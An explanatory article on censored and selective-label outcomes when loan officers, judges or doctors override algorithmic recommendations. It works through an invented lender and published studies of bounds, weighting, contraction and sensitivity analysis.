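# Censored outcomes when users override AI recommendations

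## What goes unseen when a person overrides an AI recommendation?

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use AI systems to recommend decisions based on people's records, but a loan officer, judge or other person makes the final choice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such tools in criminal justice, a figure from 2019. In many kinds of work, rejecting the system's advice also removes any evidence about whether the advice was good. If a loan officer turns down an applicant the system recommended, the applicant can neither repay nor default, so nobody can check what she would have done.

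A censored outcome is a result that goes unobserved because of the decision itself. Censored outcomes matter because people use the outcomes they do observe, which are an unrepresentative sample, to measure an AI system's accuracy and decide how far to trust it.

### Recommendations, decisions and the two possible outcomes

R is the AI's recommendation, coded as 1 for going ahead (lending, releasing, treating, hiring) and 0 for not going ahead. D is the person's final decision, coded the same way. The person overrides the AI when D differs from R. Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the person goes ahead and Y(0) if the person refrains. Only one of them happens, and the other is called the counterfactual outcome.

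*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses this notation in a hiring example. An applicant's ability Y* is 1 if she would be a good worker and 0 if not, and hiring her costs c, which is between 0 and 1. Then Y(1) = Y* − c and Y(0) = 0. The firm knows in advance that not hiring is worth 0 for every applicant, so all the uncertainty is about Y(1), which the firm sees only if it hires. The same is true of loans. The model also allows the AI to give no recommendation, in which case there is nothing to override.

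Some papers on bail swap the 0 and 1. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses D = 0 for release without a deposit and D = 1 for cash bail, so Y(0) in its formulas is the outcome if the person is released. The paper also states the notation's assumption that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how the decision-maker reached it. A judge who tells an arrestee what the AI recommended might change the arrestee's behaviour directly, and then a single Y for each decision would no longer be enough.

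### One thousand loan applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, and its AI system recommends approving 700 and denying 300. A loan officer makes the final decision on each. Because this lender is invented, the example can include how the loans the officer refused would have turned out, which no real lender would know.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advises approval (700)** | 560 agreed approvals. **Outcome seen:** 504 repay, 56 default | 140 withholding overrides. **Outcome censored:** 119 would have repaid, 21 would have defaulted |
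| **AI advises denial (300)** | 60 go-ahead overrides. **Outcome seen:** 42 repay, 18 default | 240 agreed refusals. **Outcome censored:** 120 would have repaid, 120 would have defaulted |

When the AI advises going ahead and the person refuses (a withholding override), nobody sees what would have happened. The result is visible when the AI advises against going ahead and the person does so anyway (a go-ahead override). In lending, a decision is right if it approves somebody who repays or refuses somebody who would default, and the same rule applies to the AI's advice.

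The officer and the AI disagreed about 200 applicants. The officer approved 60 of them against the AI's advice, and 18 defaulted, so the AI was right in 30% of the disagreements with a visible result. She denied the other 140, of whom 119 would have repaid, as the AI predicted. Over all 200 disagreements, the AI was right 137 times, or 68.5%. An officer who carefully reviewed every disagreement with a visible result would conclude that she was right 70% of the time, when she was right in only 31.5% of all the disagreements.

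Withholding overrides tend to hide the AI's successes, and go-ahead overrides tend to expose its errors. But the withholding overrides also hid 21 of the AI's mistakes, and the go-ahead overrides exposed 18 of its successes. The visible outcomes are skewed against the AI because most of the people it approves are good risks, while the officer approves the more promising of those it would deny. If instead only 40 of the 140 refused applicants would have repaid, the AI would have been right in 58 of the 200 disagreements, or 29%, but the lender's files would look the same.

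*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that D'Amour advised as a graduate student, which wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer had made, D'Amour could check whether the borrower had defaulted, as the model predicted. When the model would have made a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment data. The company could therefore measure how much the model would save by refusing people, but struggled to measure the effect of lending to more of them.

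Missing outcomes distort measured accuracy across all cases, not only those where the officer and the AI disagree. The invented lender knows the results of 620 loans, on which the officer was right 546 times (88.1%) and the AI 522 times (84.2%). Over all 1,000 applicants, the officer was right 687 times (68.7%) and the AI 761 times (76.1%). The lender's files therefore overstate the accuracy of both and make the officer look more accurate than the AI when she is less accurate. Her accuracy falls more in the full count because the files omit all 239 of her wrong refusals.

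Counting right decisions treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which a lender may not accept. The officer lends to 74 people who default and turns away 239 who would repay. Following the AI throughout would have meant lending to 77 defaulters and turning away 162 repayers. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a wrong approval a weight of 1 and a needless refusal a weight of ℓ. The AI's total is then 77 + 162ℓ and the officer's is 74 + 239ℓ, so the AI does better whenever ℓ is above 3/77, or about 0.04. The officer does better only if one bad loan is worse than about 26 lost good customers. A lender on very thin margins might believe that, though the applicants would presumably disagree. D'Amour points out that the visible mistakes, which are loans that default, mostly hurt the lender, while needless refusals go unseen and mostly hurt the applicant.

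### When the officer and the AI agree

Mistakes also go unseen when the officer and the AI agree. Both turned down the same 240 people, half of whom would have repaid. Because there was no disagreement and no loan, nobody notices these 120 wrongful denials, which make up about half of the AI's 239 mistakes.

Warranted trust is trust that matches how often the AI is right on the cases in question, and here it differs between approvals and denials. The AI is right about 623 of the 700 applicants it approves (89%) but only 138 of the 300 it denies (46%). An officer who knew this would rely heavily on the approvals and hardly at all on the denials. The officer in the example rejects a fifth of the approvals and accepts four-fifths of the denials, and her experience gives her little reason to do otherwise. She sees outcomes only for the 60 denials she overrode. If she had accepted all 300 denials,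 the lender would have refused loans to 162 people who would have repaid, and it would have no outcomes to check the denials against.

How many outcomes go unseen depends on whether people usually override the recommendation to be stricter or more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that predicts whether an arrestee will miss court dates or commit new crimes. A fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. In the interim data, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and overrode it in 232. In 162 of those, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. In the other 70, the recommendation was a signature bond and the judge required cash bail. About 70% of the overrides in Dane County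 therefore let researchers observe the outcome the tool tries to predict, compared with 30% at the invented lender, because the judge was usually more lenient than the tool and the loan officer was usually stricter. Another 173 people received cash bail as recommended, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had been given a signature bond.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for data in which past human decisions determined which cases have a known outcome, called a label in machine learning. In the paper's bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases him.

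The cases with labels are not a random sample of all cases, and this changes what a model learns from them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) describes this as a change in the question being answered. The lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but a model trained on the lender's files predicts whether she will repay *given that an officer approved her*. In the example, 88% of approved applicants repay, while 78.5% of all applicants would.

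Some of that difference comes from the AI's advice, and some comes from the officer's own judgment. Among the people the AI would approve, 90% of those she approved repaid, and 85% of those she refused would have. Among the people the AI would deny, 70% of those she approved repaid, and 50% of those she refused would have. She evidently notices something in an interview or a bank statement that the AI's data leave out. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the problem is compounded when a decision-maker sees more than the records contain, since nobody can then assume that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same paperwork.

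### Full feedback, one-sided feedback and treatment choice

Some overrides hide no outcome. If a forecast predicts rain and you leave your umbrella at home, you still find out whether it rained. This is full feedback, meaning that you see the outcome whatever you decide. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call such targets decision-independent in *Ground(less) Truth*. Their examples include the nutritional content of a meal and the number of objects in a picture. They observe that laboratory studies of people working with AI often use such tasks, whereas real deployments often involve outcomes that the decision affects. An experimenter can therefore score every answer a participant gives, but a bank cannot score every decision its loan officers make.

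A lender gets one-sided feedback, since it learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) gives hiring and college admissions as further examples; a college sees grades only for the students it admits. Learning theorists call this "apple tasting", presumably because you have to taste an apple to learn whether it is good. Bechavod and Roth stress that going ahead reveals both the result of that choice and whether refusing would have been better. If a borrower defaults, the lender knows it should have refused, because the result of refusing was already known. So when a person goes ahead against an AI's recommendation to refuse, the outcome clearly shows whether the advice was right.

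An override is much harder to judge when each option has its own uncertain result, as when a doctor chooses between a drug and an operation. Only the chosen option's result is observed, which learning theorists call bandit feedback. Suppose the AI advises the operation, the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient recovers. The patient might have recovered faster after surgery, or might have died from it, so the recovery doesn't show that the doctor was right, even though it feels like a vindication. Every case has a censored outcome, including those in which the doctor follows the AI's advice. The same is true of job programmes for the unemployed. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that suggested to caseworkers the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, and a jobseeker's later employment could show how the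 chosen programme went but not how the suggested one would have gone.

Many real tasks fit one of these structures only roughly. Bail is the standard example of one-sided feedback, since a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. But in Dane County some arrestees pay cash bail and go home, while others with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The court may record a new arrest after either decision, and the outcome after cash bail does not show what would have happened under a signature bond. Bail there is therefore partly a treatment-choice problem.

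A biopsy is closer to the loan example. A doctor who takes the tissue sample learns whether there was a cancer, and so whether the AI's advice was sound. Without a biopsy, the doctor learns nothing that day, and any later feedback comes mainly when a missed cancer causes symptoms. In hiring, the employer sees how the people it hires perform but has no reason to hear how a rejected candidate does in another job.

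In fraud screening, either a strict or a lenient decision can leave the outcome unknown. If a card issuer lets a suspicious payment through, the customer's complaint, or lack of one, shows whether it was fraud. If the issuer blocks the payment, it doesn't find out unless somebody contacts the customer. A benefits office finds out whether a claim is fraudulent if it investigates, but not if it closes the file without investigating.

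A programmer who rejects an AI's code suggestion usually writes something else, and the tests then run on the replacement. As when a doctor chooses between treatments, only the chosen option's result is observed. Unlike the doctor, though, the programmer could easily run the rejected version in a separate copy of the code, so its result is missing because nobody runs it.

### The analyst and the user

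The analyst who evaluates the AI system and the user who decides, case by case, how far to follow it both need the missing outcomes, but they start from very different positions. The analyst at the lender has the full log of 1,000 recommendations, 1,000 decisions and 620 results. D'Amour adds that an analyst can run an AI system on past cases to see what it would have recommended, even if it wasn't used on them at the time, but nobody can ask an officer to decide an old case again as though she had never seen the AI's advice. The analyst may also be able to compare officers who approve different shares of similar applicants. Any attempt to estimate the AI's true accuracy draws on this information.

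A loan officer sees her own cases one at a time and hears about repayment months later, if at all. De Véricourt and Gurkan, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a decision-maker who supervises a machine and can check whether it was correct only when she acts, for instance by ordering a biopsy. They call this verification bias. Unlike an analyst's opinion of the AI, the user's opinion affects what evidence she gets next. An officer who distrusts the AI's approvals refuses more of them, so she sees fewer of the cases where it was right.

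The analyst and the officer can therefore end up with opposite views of the same system. The analyst might work out that the AI was right in 137 of the 200 disputes, while the officer remembers the 42 people who repaid after it had advised her to turn them down.

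## Can the AI's true accuracy be recovered from existing records?

An analyst can't determine exactly how accurate the AI is from the lender's records, because 380 of the 1,000 applicants never got a loan. The analyst can calculate the highest and lowest accuracy consistent with the records, and narrow that range with assumptions about the applicants the officer refused. Most research on selective labels is about which assumptions are reasonable and what goes wrong when they are false.

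### Why scoring the known cases misleads

Scoring the AI on the 620 applicants with a known outcome gives an accuracy of 84.2%, when the true figure is 76.1%. Some other measures are much less accurate, such as the share of defaulters the AI catches by advising against the loan. The AI advised against 18 of the 74 applicants who defaulted, or 24%, but against 138 of the 215 who defaulted or would have defaulted if given a loan, or 64%. The officer usually follows advice to deny, so most of the defaulters the AI catches never get a loan and are never recorded as defaulters.

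Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias, or partial verification bias. To judge a new diagnostic test, researchers compare it with a definitive one, such as a biopsy, but doctors order the definitive test for only some patients. This can bias estimates of the new test's accuracy (Begg and Greenes, 1983, cited in Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*). If doctors mainly order biopsies after a positive result, the cases the new test missed stay undiscovered, and the test seems to catch more disease than it does. At the lender the bias runs the other way, because a prediction of default makes a loan, and therefore an observed outcome, less likely.

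Credit scorers face the same problem when they estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022), which cites Hand and Henley (1993) as an example, the usual practice is to apply a coarse adjustment to the default rate among accepted applicants and assign the result to the rejected ones. No one can tell from the lender's records whether the adjustment was the right size.

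In a severe case from medicine, Schubert and his co-authors trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Doctors decide on those treatments after catheterization, an invasive test, so only catheterized patients had a label. Among those patients, the models had an AUROC between 0.740 and 0.770. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and guessing scores 0.5. For patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, the researchers checked the predictions against major heart events in the next 30 days, and the scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478.

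These outcomes differ, and a patient can have a heart event for reasons unrelated to a missed diagnosis. But a poor substitute outcome should mostly move a score towards 0.5, so scores below 0.5 suggest that the models had learned a pattern that was reversed for untested patients.

### When the records explain the refusal

Outcomes are "missing at random" if, among cases with the same recorded features, whether you see the outcome doesn't depend on what it would be. Suppose the officer had looked only at the AI's advice, approving a random 80% of the applicants it recommended and a random 20% of the rest. The approved applicants in each group would then be a random sample of that group.

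In that case the analyst could fix the problem with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each approved applicant as one divided by her chance of approval. An approved applicant counts as 1.25 people if the AI recommended her and as 5 if it advised against her. The 504 repayers the AI recommended become 630, the 18 defaulters it advised against become 90, and the AI's estimated accuracy is 72.0%. The same calculation puts the officer's estimated accuracy at 63.2%.

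The weighted estimate improves on the raw figures because it correctly puts the AI ahead. But it puts the AI's accuracy about four points too low, because the officer didn't choose at random. Of the 60 people she approved against the AI's advice, 30% defaulted. The weighting assumes that the other 240 would have defaulted at the same rate, when in fact half of them would have.

Doubly robust estimates combine weighting with a model that predicts outcomes. The analyst starts with a predicted outcome for every applicant, including the refused ones. For each approved applicant, she takes the gap between the real outcome and the prediction, multiplies it by the applicant's weight and adds it to the prediction. If the predictions are right on average, the gaps cancel out. If the weights are right, the gaps correct the errors in the predictions. So the estimate is right if either part is right,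 which helps when the analyst is unsure how officers made their decisions. It can't correct for information missing from the records, because both parts assume that applicants with the same file are alike.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses weighting to estimate the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups. It obtains an exact answer only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

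### When only the person saw the reason

If the officer refuses people because of something she noticed in an interview, the outcomes are "missing not at random". Among the applicants the AI recommended, those she refuses are worse risks than those she approves, and weighting based on the files cannot correct for that difference.

Chen, Li and Mao tested this in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025), using 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended partly on a hidden variable, built from the part of repayment that the recorded features did not predict. They then deleted the outcomes of the loans that the simulated officers refused. Classifiers trained with weights based on the recorded features did about as well as those trained with no correction.

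Hidden reasons can also reverse what a model learns, and Schubert and his co-authors explain their heart models this way. Some heart conditions don't show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs and 20 of them have such a condition. Doctors test 12 of the 20 because of their symptoms or blood results, and they also test 29 of the other 980. The condition is present in 29% of the 41 tested patients and in fewer than 1% of the 959 untested patients. A model trained only on tested patients, with only their ECGs as input, will learn that a normal ECG means a 29% risk, and it may rank these patients above people whose ECGs look mildly abnormal.

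Similarly, if a bank's loan officers approve people with very low incomes only when they have seen something reassuring, such as a signed contract for a new job, the low-income borrowers in its files will have good repayment records. A model trained on those files could treat a low income as a sign that an applicant will repay.

Choosing a prediction target that the recorded data can reveal is a partial remedy. Models that the same researchers trained on heart conditions with clear ECG signs kept an AUROC between 0.680 and 0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. This remedy is harder for a lender, which can't easily tell which defaults were predictable from its files.

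### Kinds of case that nobody approves

Weighting also fails if some kinds of applicant never get approved. Suppose the officer never lends to anyone with a recent bankruptcy. Their chance of approval is zero, so their weight, which is one divided by that chance, is undefined. The analyst can leave these applicants out, which changes the population the estimate describes, or extrapolate to them from a model fitted to everyone else. Very small chances are a problem too. If officers approve one in a hundred applicants of some kind, each approved applicant counts as a hundred, and a single default can change the estimate a lot.

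*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is normal under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to refuse never get a label. Its example is New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Court records can't show how often such defendants would return for trial if released, even if the records contain everything the judge knew.

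The paper proposes filling the gap with the experts' judgment. The analyst first trains a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because every case has a recorded decision. She then selects the cases where the predicted chance of approval is below a small threshold, 5% in the paper, and records the outcome the experts evidently expected as if it had happened. Finally, she weights the remaining cases, where the chance of approval is not close to zero.

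The paper tested the method on the first report about each of 47,305 children to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which reports to investigate, and the files then show whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. The method made little difference because there were few reports that staff were almost certain to dismiss. It helped on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers had made the confident dismissals correct, but they could see the benefit only when they tested on data that included the filled-in labels.

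The method depends on consistent refusals being correct, which the records can't confirm. The researchers acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception. The risk is greater where an AI has already been giving advice. Officers may consistently refuse a kind of applicant because the AI advised it, in which case scoring the AI against those refusals amounts to comparing it with itself. If an analyst at the invented lender recorded all 240 agreed refusals as defaults, she would wrongly count 120 of the AI's denials as correct.

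*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It applies standard accuracy measures only to cases whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' explicit guesses about what would have happened, treating them as imperfect evidence and keeping them separate from the real outcomes so that they aren't mistaken for data.

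### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can calculate the AI's best and worst possible accuracy in the disagreements without assuming anything about the refused applicants. Of the 200 disagreements, 60 have a known outcome, and the AI was right in 18 of those. If all 140 people the officer refused against the AI's advice would have defaulted, the AI was right in 18 of 200, or 9%. If all of them would have repaid, it was right in 158 of 200, or 79%. The records would be the same for any share in between. Rambachan and his co-authors trace this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who developed it from 1989 onwards.

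Over all 1,000 applicants, the AI's accuracy lies between 52.2% and 90.2%. Its accuracy relative to the officer's is less uncertain, because the two are either both right or both wrong on each of the 240 agreed refusals. The AI could be anywhere from 16.4 points less accurate than the officer to 11.6 points more accurate. This 28-point range is twice the share of applicants with withholding overrides (140 of 1,000, or 14%).

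In D'Amour's general rule, the width of the range equals the share of cases that the person refused and the AI would have approved, multiplied by 1 + ℓ, where ℓ is the loss from a needless refusal relative to the loss from a wrong approval. A lender can therefore tell how much its files could reveal about whether its officers or the AI decide better before it looks at any repayment records. If officers rarely reject the AI's approvals, the range is narrow, however many refusals they and the AI agree on.

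Wide bounds can still answer some questions. Of the 700 people the AI recommended, 504 are known to have repaid, so the share who would repay is at least 72%, whatever the 140 people with missing outcomes would have done. If lending to someone who defaults and denying someone who would repay count as equally bad mistakes, lending to all 700 is therefore better than lending to none of them. For the 300 people the AI advised against, the share who would repay could be anywhere from 14% to 94%, so the records don't show whether the AI's denials are sensible.

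*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez) measures accuracy by the share of wrong classifications and fairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates. Without assuming anything about who got selected, it tests whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier, meaning that no alternative improves accuracy for one group, or fairness, without making something else worse. If the algorithm can't be on the frontier, the paper constructs one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result depends on the fairness measure, which doesn't require outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also notes that approval rates don't require outcomes, and uses a model to predict the unseen outcomes for fairness measures that do. The frontier paper is a preliminary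 draft and has no published applications to real data yet.

The lender can learn more from its files if it showed officers the AI's advice in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. Suppose officers saw no advice for a second batch of 1,000 applicants and approved 630, of whom 532 repaid and 98 defaulted. Officers who saw the advice made 546 good loans and 74 bad ones, which is 14 more good loans and 24 fewer bad ones. Nobody knows how many good applicants were in either batch, but random assignment makes the two numbers about equal, so lending to 14 more of them means turning away 14 fewer. Apart from chance, then, the advice led to exactly 38 more correct decisions per 1,000. D'Amour explains that this follows from a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues. The result compares officers with and without the AI, and doesn't cover the AI acting alone.

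A second batch narrows the bounds on the AI's own accuracy. Suppose officers without advice lent to 550 of the 700 people the AI would have recommended, and 480 repaid and 70 defaulted. The first batch shows that at least 504 of every 700 such people repay, and the second shows that at least 70 default. Together they leave 126 people in doubt, compared with 140 for the first batch alone and 150 for the second. D'Amour notes that the pooled bound is tighter than one based only on the most permissive group of decision-makers.

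### Comparing officers who approve different shares

Most lenders have some officers who approve more people than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation in a method called contraction, which doesn't require an experiment. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to officers at random. Our officer approved 620 of her 1,000 applicants, of whom 74 defaulted, and a more lenient colleague approved 800 of 1,000, of whom 125 defaulted. The analyst ranks the colleague's 800 borrowers, whose outcomes are all known, by the AI's risk score and removes the riskiest 180, leaving 620, the same number our officer approved. If 60 of these defaulted, the AI's ranking gives 60 bad loans per 1,000 applicants, compared with our officer's 74 at the same approval rate.

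Contraction works even if officers rely on information missing from the files, because it uses only real outcomes and removes people by a score that the analyst can calculate. It requires applicants to be randomly assigned to officers. If the most lenient officer works at a branch with richer customers, the default rate among her borrowers is a poor guide to how the AI would do elsewhere. Contraction also can't assess a policy that approves more people than she does, and the estimate will be noisy if she handled few cases.

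The 620 people left over are those the AI ranked highest among the people the colleague approved, not among all 1,000. If she turned down 40 people the AI would have chosen, contraction replaces them with 40 others. If she had good reasons for rejecting them that aren't in the files, the AI looks better than it would be on its own.

Chen and her co-authors analyse the same variation between decision-makers more formally, using the assigned officer as an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects who gets a loan but has no other connection with who repays. The method requires that officers differ in whom they approve, that the lender doesn't match officers to applicants by hidden features, and that the officer affects repayment only through the loan itself. The last condition would fail if some officers coached their borrowers through difficult months.

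Each officer's files then give a range for the share of applicants who would repay. Our officer saw 546 people repay and refused 380, so the share is between 54.6% and 92.6%. The lenient colleague saw 675 repay and refused 200, so it is between 67.5% and 87.5%. The two officers saw the same sort of people, so the true share must lie in both ranges. Here the colleague's range sits inside our officer's, so our officer's files don't narrow it further. Combining the ranges helps when it is done separately for each kind of applicant, because one officer may be more willing to lend to the self-employed and another to students. Chen and her co-authors prove that the resulting bounds are tight, meaning they can't be narrowed without further assumptions.

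They also work out what an exact figure would require. With two officers, and ignoring recorded features, the formula divides the difference in good loans by the difference in total loans. The colleague made 129 more good loans than our officer and 180 more loans overall, which gives 71.7%. The true share of applicants who would repay is 78.5%. The formula underestimates this share because it treats the borderline applicants on whom the officers differ as typical of everyone.

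The formula is right only if the difference between officers' approval rates is not systematically larger for applicants with better or worse hidden prospects. Chen and her co-authors show that this holds if, for example, the files contain everything that predicts repayment, or every officer gives hidden information the same additive weight, but they regard the condition as often implausible. In their loan simulations, classifiers trained to do well in the worst case within the bounds were more accurate than classifiers based on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held. They suggest this is because the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate. An analyst therefore seems to lose little by using a range instead of an exact estimate.

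### How different would the refused applicants have to be?

Worst-case bounds allow for possibilities that no lender would take seriously, such as all 140 refused applicants defaulting. Sensitivity analysis narrows the bounds by letting the analyst limit how much riskier refused applicants can be than approved applicants with the same records. Rambachan and his co-authors set this limit with Γ, so that refused applicants may be up to Γ times as likely to default. When Γ is 1, outcomes are missing at random, and as Γ grows, the bounds widen towards the worst case.

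At the invented lender, 10% of the approved applicants whom the AI had recommended defaulted. If the 140 applicants whom the AI recommended but the lender refused were between one and two times as likely to default, 14 to 28 of them would have defaulted, and the AI was right in 130 to 144 of the 200 disagreements. The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | AI right in disagreements | AI's accuracy minus the officer's |
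|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 30% (of 60) | −3.9 points |
| Weighting by the AI's advice | 72% | +8.8 points |
| Worst-case bounds | 9% to 79% | −16.4 to +11.6 points |
| Sensitivity analysis, Γ from 1 to 2 | 65% to 72% | +6.0 to +8.8 points |
| Truth | 68.5% | +7.4 points |

The narrow range in the fourth row is reliable only if 2 is a suitable limit. The 140 were actually 1.5 times as likely to default as the people the officer approved. An analyst who had set the limit at 1.25 would have got a range of about 141 to 144 correct, which misses the real figure of 137, and she could not have detected the error from the files.

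It is often more useful to ask how large Γ would have to be to change the conclusion. The officer is more accurate than the AI only if more than 58 of the 140 (over 41%) would have defaulted. Anyone who thinks she is the better judge must therefore believe that the people she refused were more than four times as likely to default as similar people she approved. A loan officer might be that perceptive, but people can at least debate this using evidence such as her notes.

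Rambachan and his co-authors applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan. The rest did not, because either the bank rejected the application or the applicant declined the bank's terms. The researchers built a credit score from the funded loans and measured its mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome. The error was 0.143 if unfunded applicants resembled funded ones, and between 0.138 and 0.182 if they could be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary score to one that allowed for Γ of 2 would change 10.1% of all decisions.

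The ordinary score also had a larger error for applicants with below-median incomes, 0.169 against 0.136 for the rest. This gap could be explained away only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded features. The researchers recommend that analysts use knowledge of the particular field to choose limits on this ratio. This is sensible, but a lender that wants to defend its score may favor a low limit.

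A substitute outcome can further narrow the range of possible accuracy if it is available for everyone. A bank might see whether a refused applicant later defaulted on a credit card. The analyst then assumes that credit card defaults match loan defaults as often among refused applicants as among approved ones with similar records. That assumption could fail if being refused a loan pushes people to borrow more on their cards.

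### Retraining the AI on the outcomes that survive

If the lender retrains its AI on its own files, the missing outcomes affect the new version's advice as well as estimates of its accuracy. Of the 300 people the AI advised against, the files show outcomes only for the 60 the officer approved. The officer was good at picking people who would repay, and 70% of the 60 did. Unless its data can distinguish the 60 from the rest, the retrained AI will predict a 70% chance of repayment for all 300, when only 54% would repay. If the lender approves anyone with at least a 60% chance, the new version will recommend all 300, including 138 who would default.

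This mistake would come to light fairly soon, since officers who followed the new advice would make loans that went bad. A model that is too pessimistic about some kind of applicant isn't corrected in this way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how serious this problem can become. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a credit score leads people to alter their finances. Earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on fresh data can lead to a stable model, which is the best one for the population it produces. That work assumed that the lender sees every outcome.

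Valdrighi and his co-authors consider a model trained only on the outcomes of people it scores above a fixed cut-off. In their example, all applicants would repay, but they fall into two groups, and limits on the model's form prevent it from scoring the larger group, 90% of the population, above the smaller one. With full data, the best available model gives everyone the same score and approves them all. But once the lender uses any model that favours the smaller group, it lends only to that group, and all of them repay. Retraining on those loans pushes the model to favour that group as strongly as its limits allow. The model ends up as far as possible from the best one, even though every prediction the lender can check was correct. The population doesn't change, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure.

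They propose keeping the refused applicants in the training data. The model learns from a person's outcome when it is known, and otherwise from a pessimistic estimate of its own error, based on the highest and lowest plausible chances that the person would repay. They prove that a model retrained this way stays within a certain distance of the stable model that full data would produce. The distance shrinks as the lender accepts more people and as the plausible ranges get narrower. They don't prove that the retraining converges, though it nearly did in their simulations.

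The simulations followed a lender with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, and approvals changed people's credit scores. The pessimistic method came closest to the full-data model. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as learning only from the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust method gave very poor results, possibly because a fixed cut-off leaves some people with no chance of approval.

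To set the plausible ranges, the method needs to know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between applicants with similar features. The main experiments supplied the correct value, which a real lender wouldn't have. Errors of up to 50% in that value did little harm. But Valdrighi et al. point out that a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn the value from the people it accepts. When they estimated it from data, they used a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender had accepted at random.

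## When people override AI advice in real work, who turns out to be right?

In several fields, people who override an algorithm do worse on average than the algorithm would have done, although a minority do better. Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, is a partial exception, because the judge there avoided some of the unnecessary cash bail that the tool recommended. None of the researchers who studied these decisions could see every outcome, so their results depend on how they handled the missing ones.

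### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) compared bail judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Fixing the release rate matters because judges who release fewer people usually see less misconduct, however well they choose them. The algorithm did substantially better than judges working alone, but the comparison left open whether judges who see an algorithm's advice and reject some of it can do better than the algorithm.

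Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this question in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges received a report on each defendant, with scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The city used the version they studied from 2016 to early 2020. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of these two kinds of misconduct, so the researchers had a clear standard for a good decision.

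Researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the rate if the algorithm had released the same number, starting with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only to release more or fewer people will match its rate exactly. She does better or worse only if she ranks defendants differently.

Outcomes are missing for defendants the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The researchers estimated the average risk of everyone below a given score by comparing judges, whom the court assigned to cases roughly at random.

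The same method would work at the invented lender. The officer approved 620 people, of whom 74 defaulted (11.9%). To estimate the AI's result, the analyst takes the 620 applicants the AI rates safest, some of whom the officer refused. Suppose that when an officer approves 70% of such applicants, 8.5% of those loans default, and that the rate is 8.9% at 80% approval and 9.3% at 90%. Extending that trend to 100% approval gives 9.7%, or about 60 defaults. The AI would therefore have made about 14 fewer bad loans while lending to the same number of people. No officer approves the whole group, so this estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the approval rates observed.

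In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

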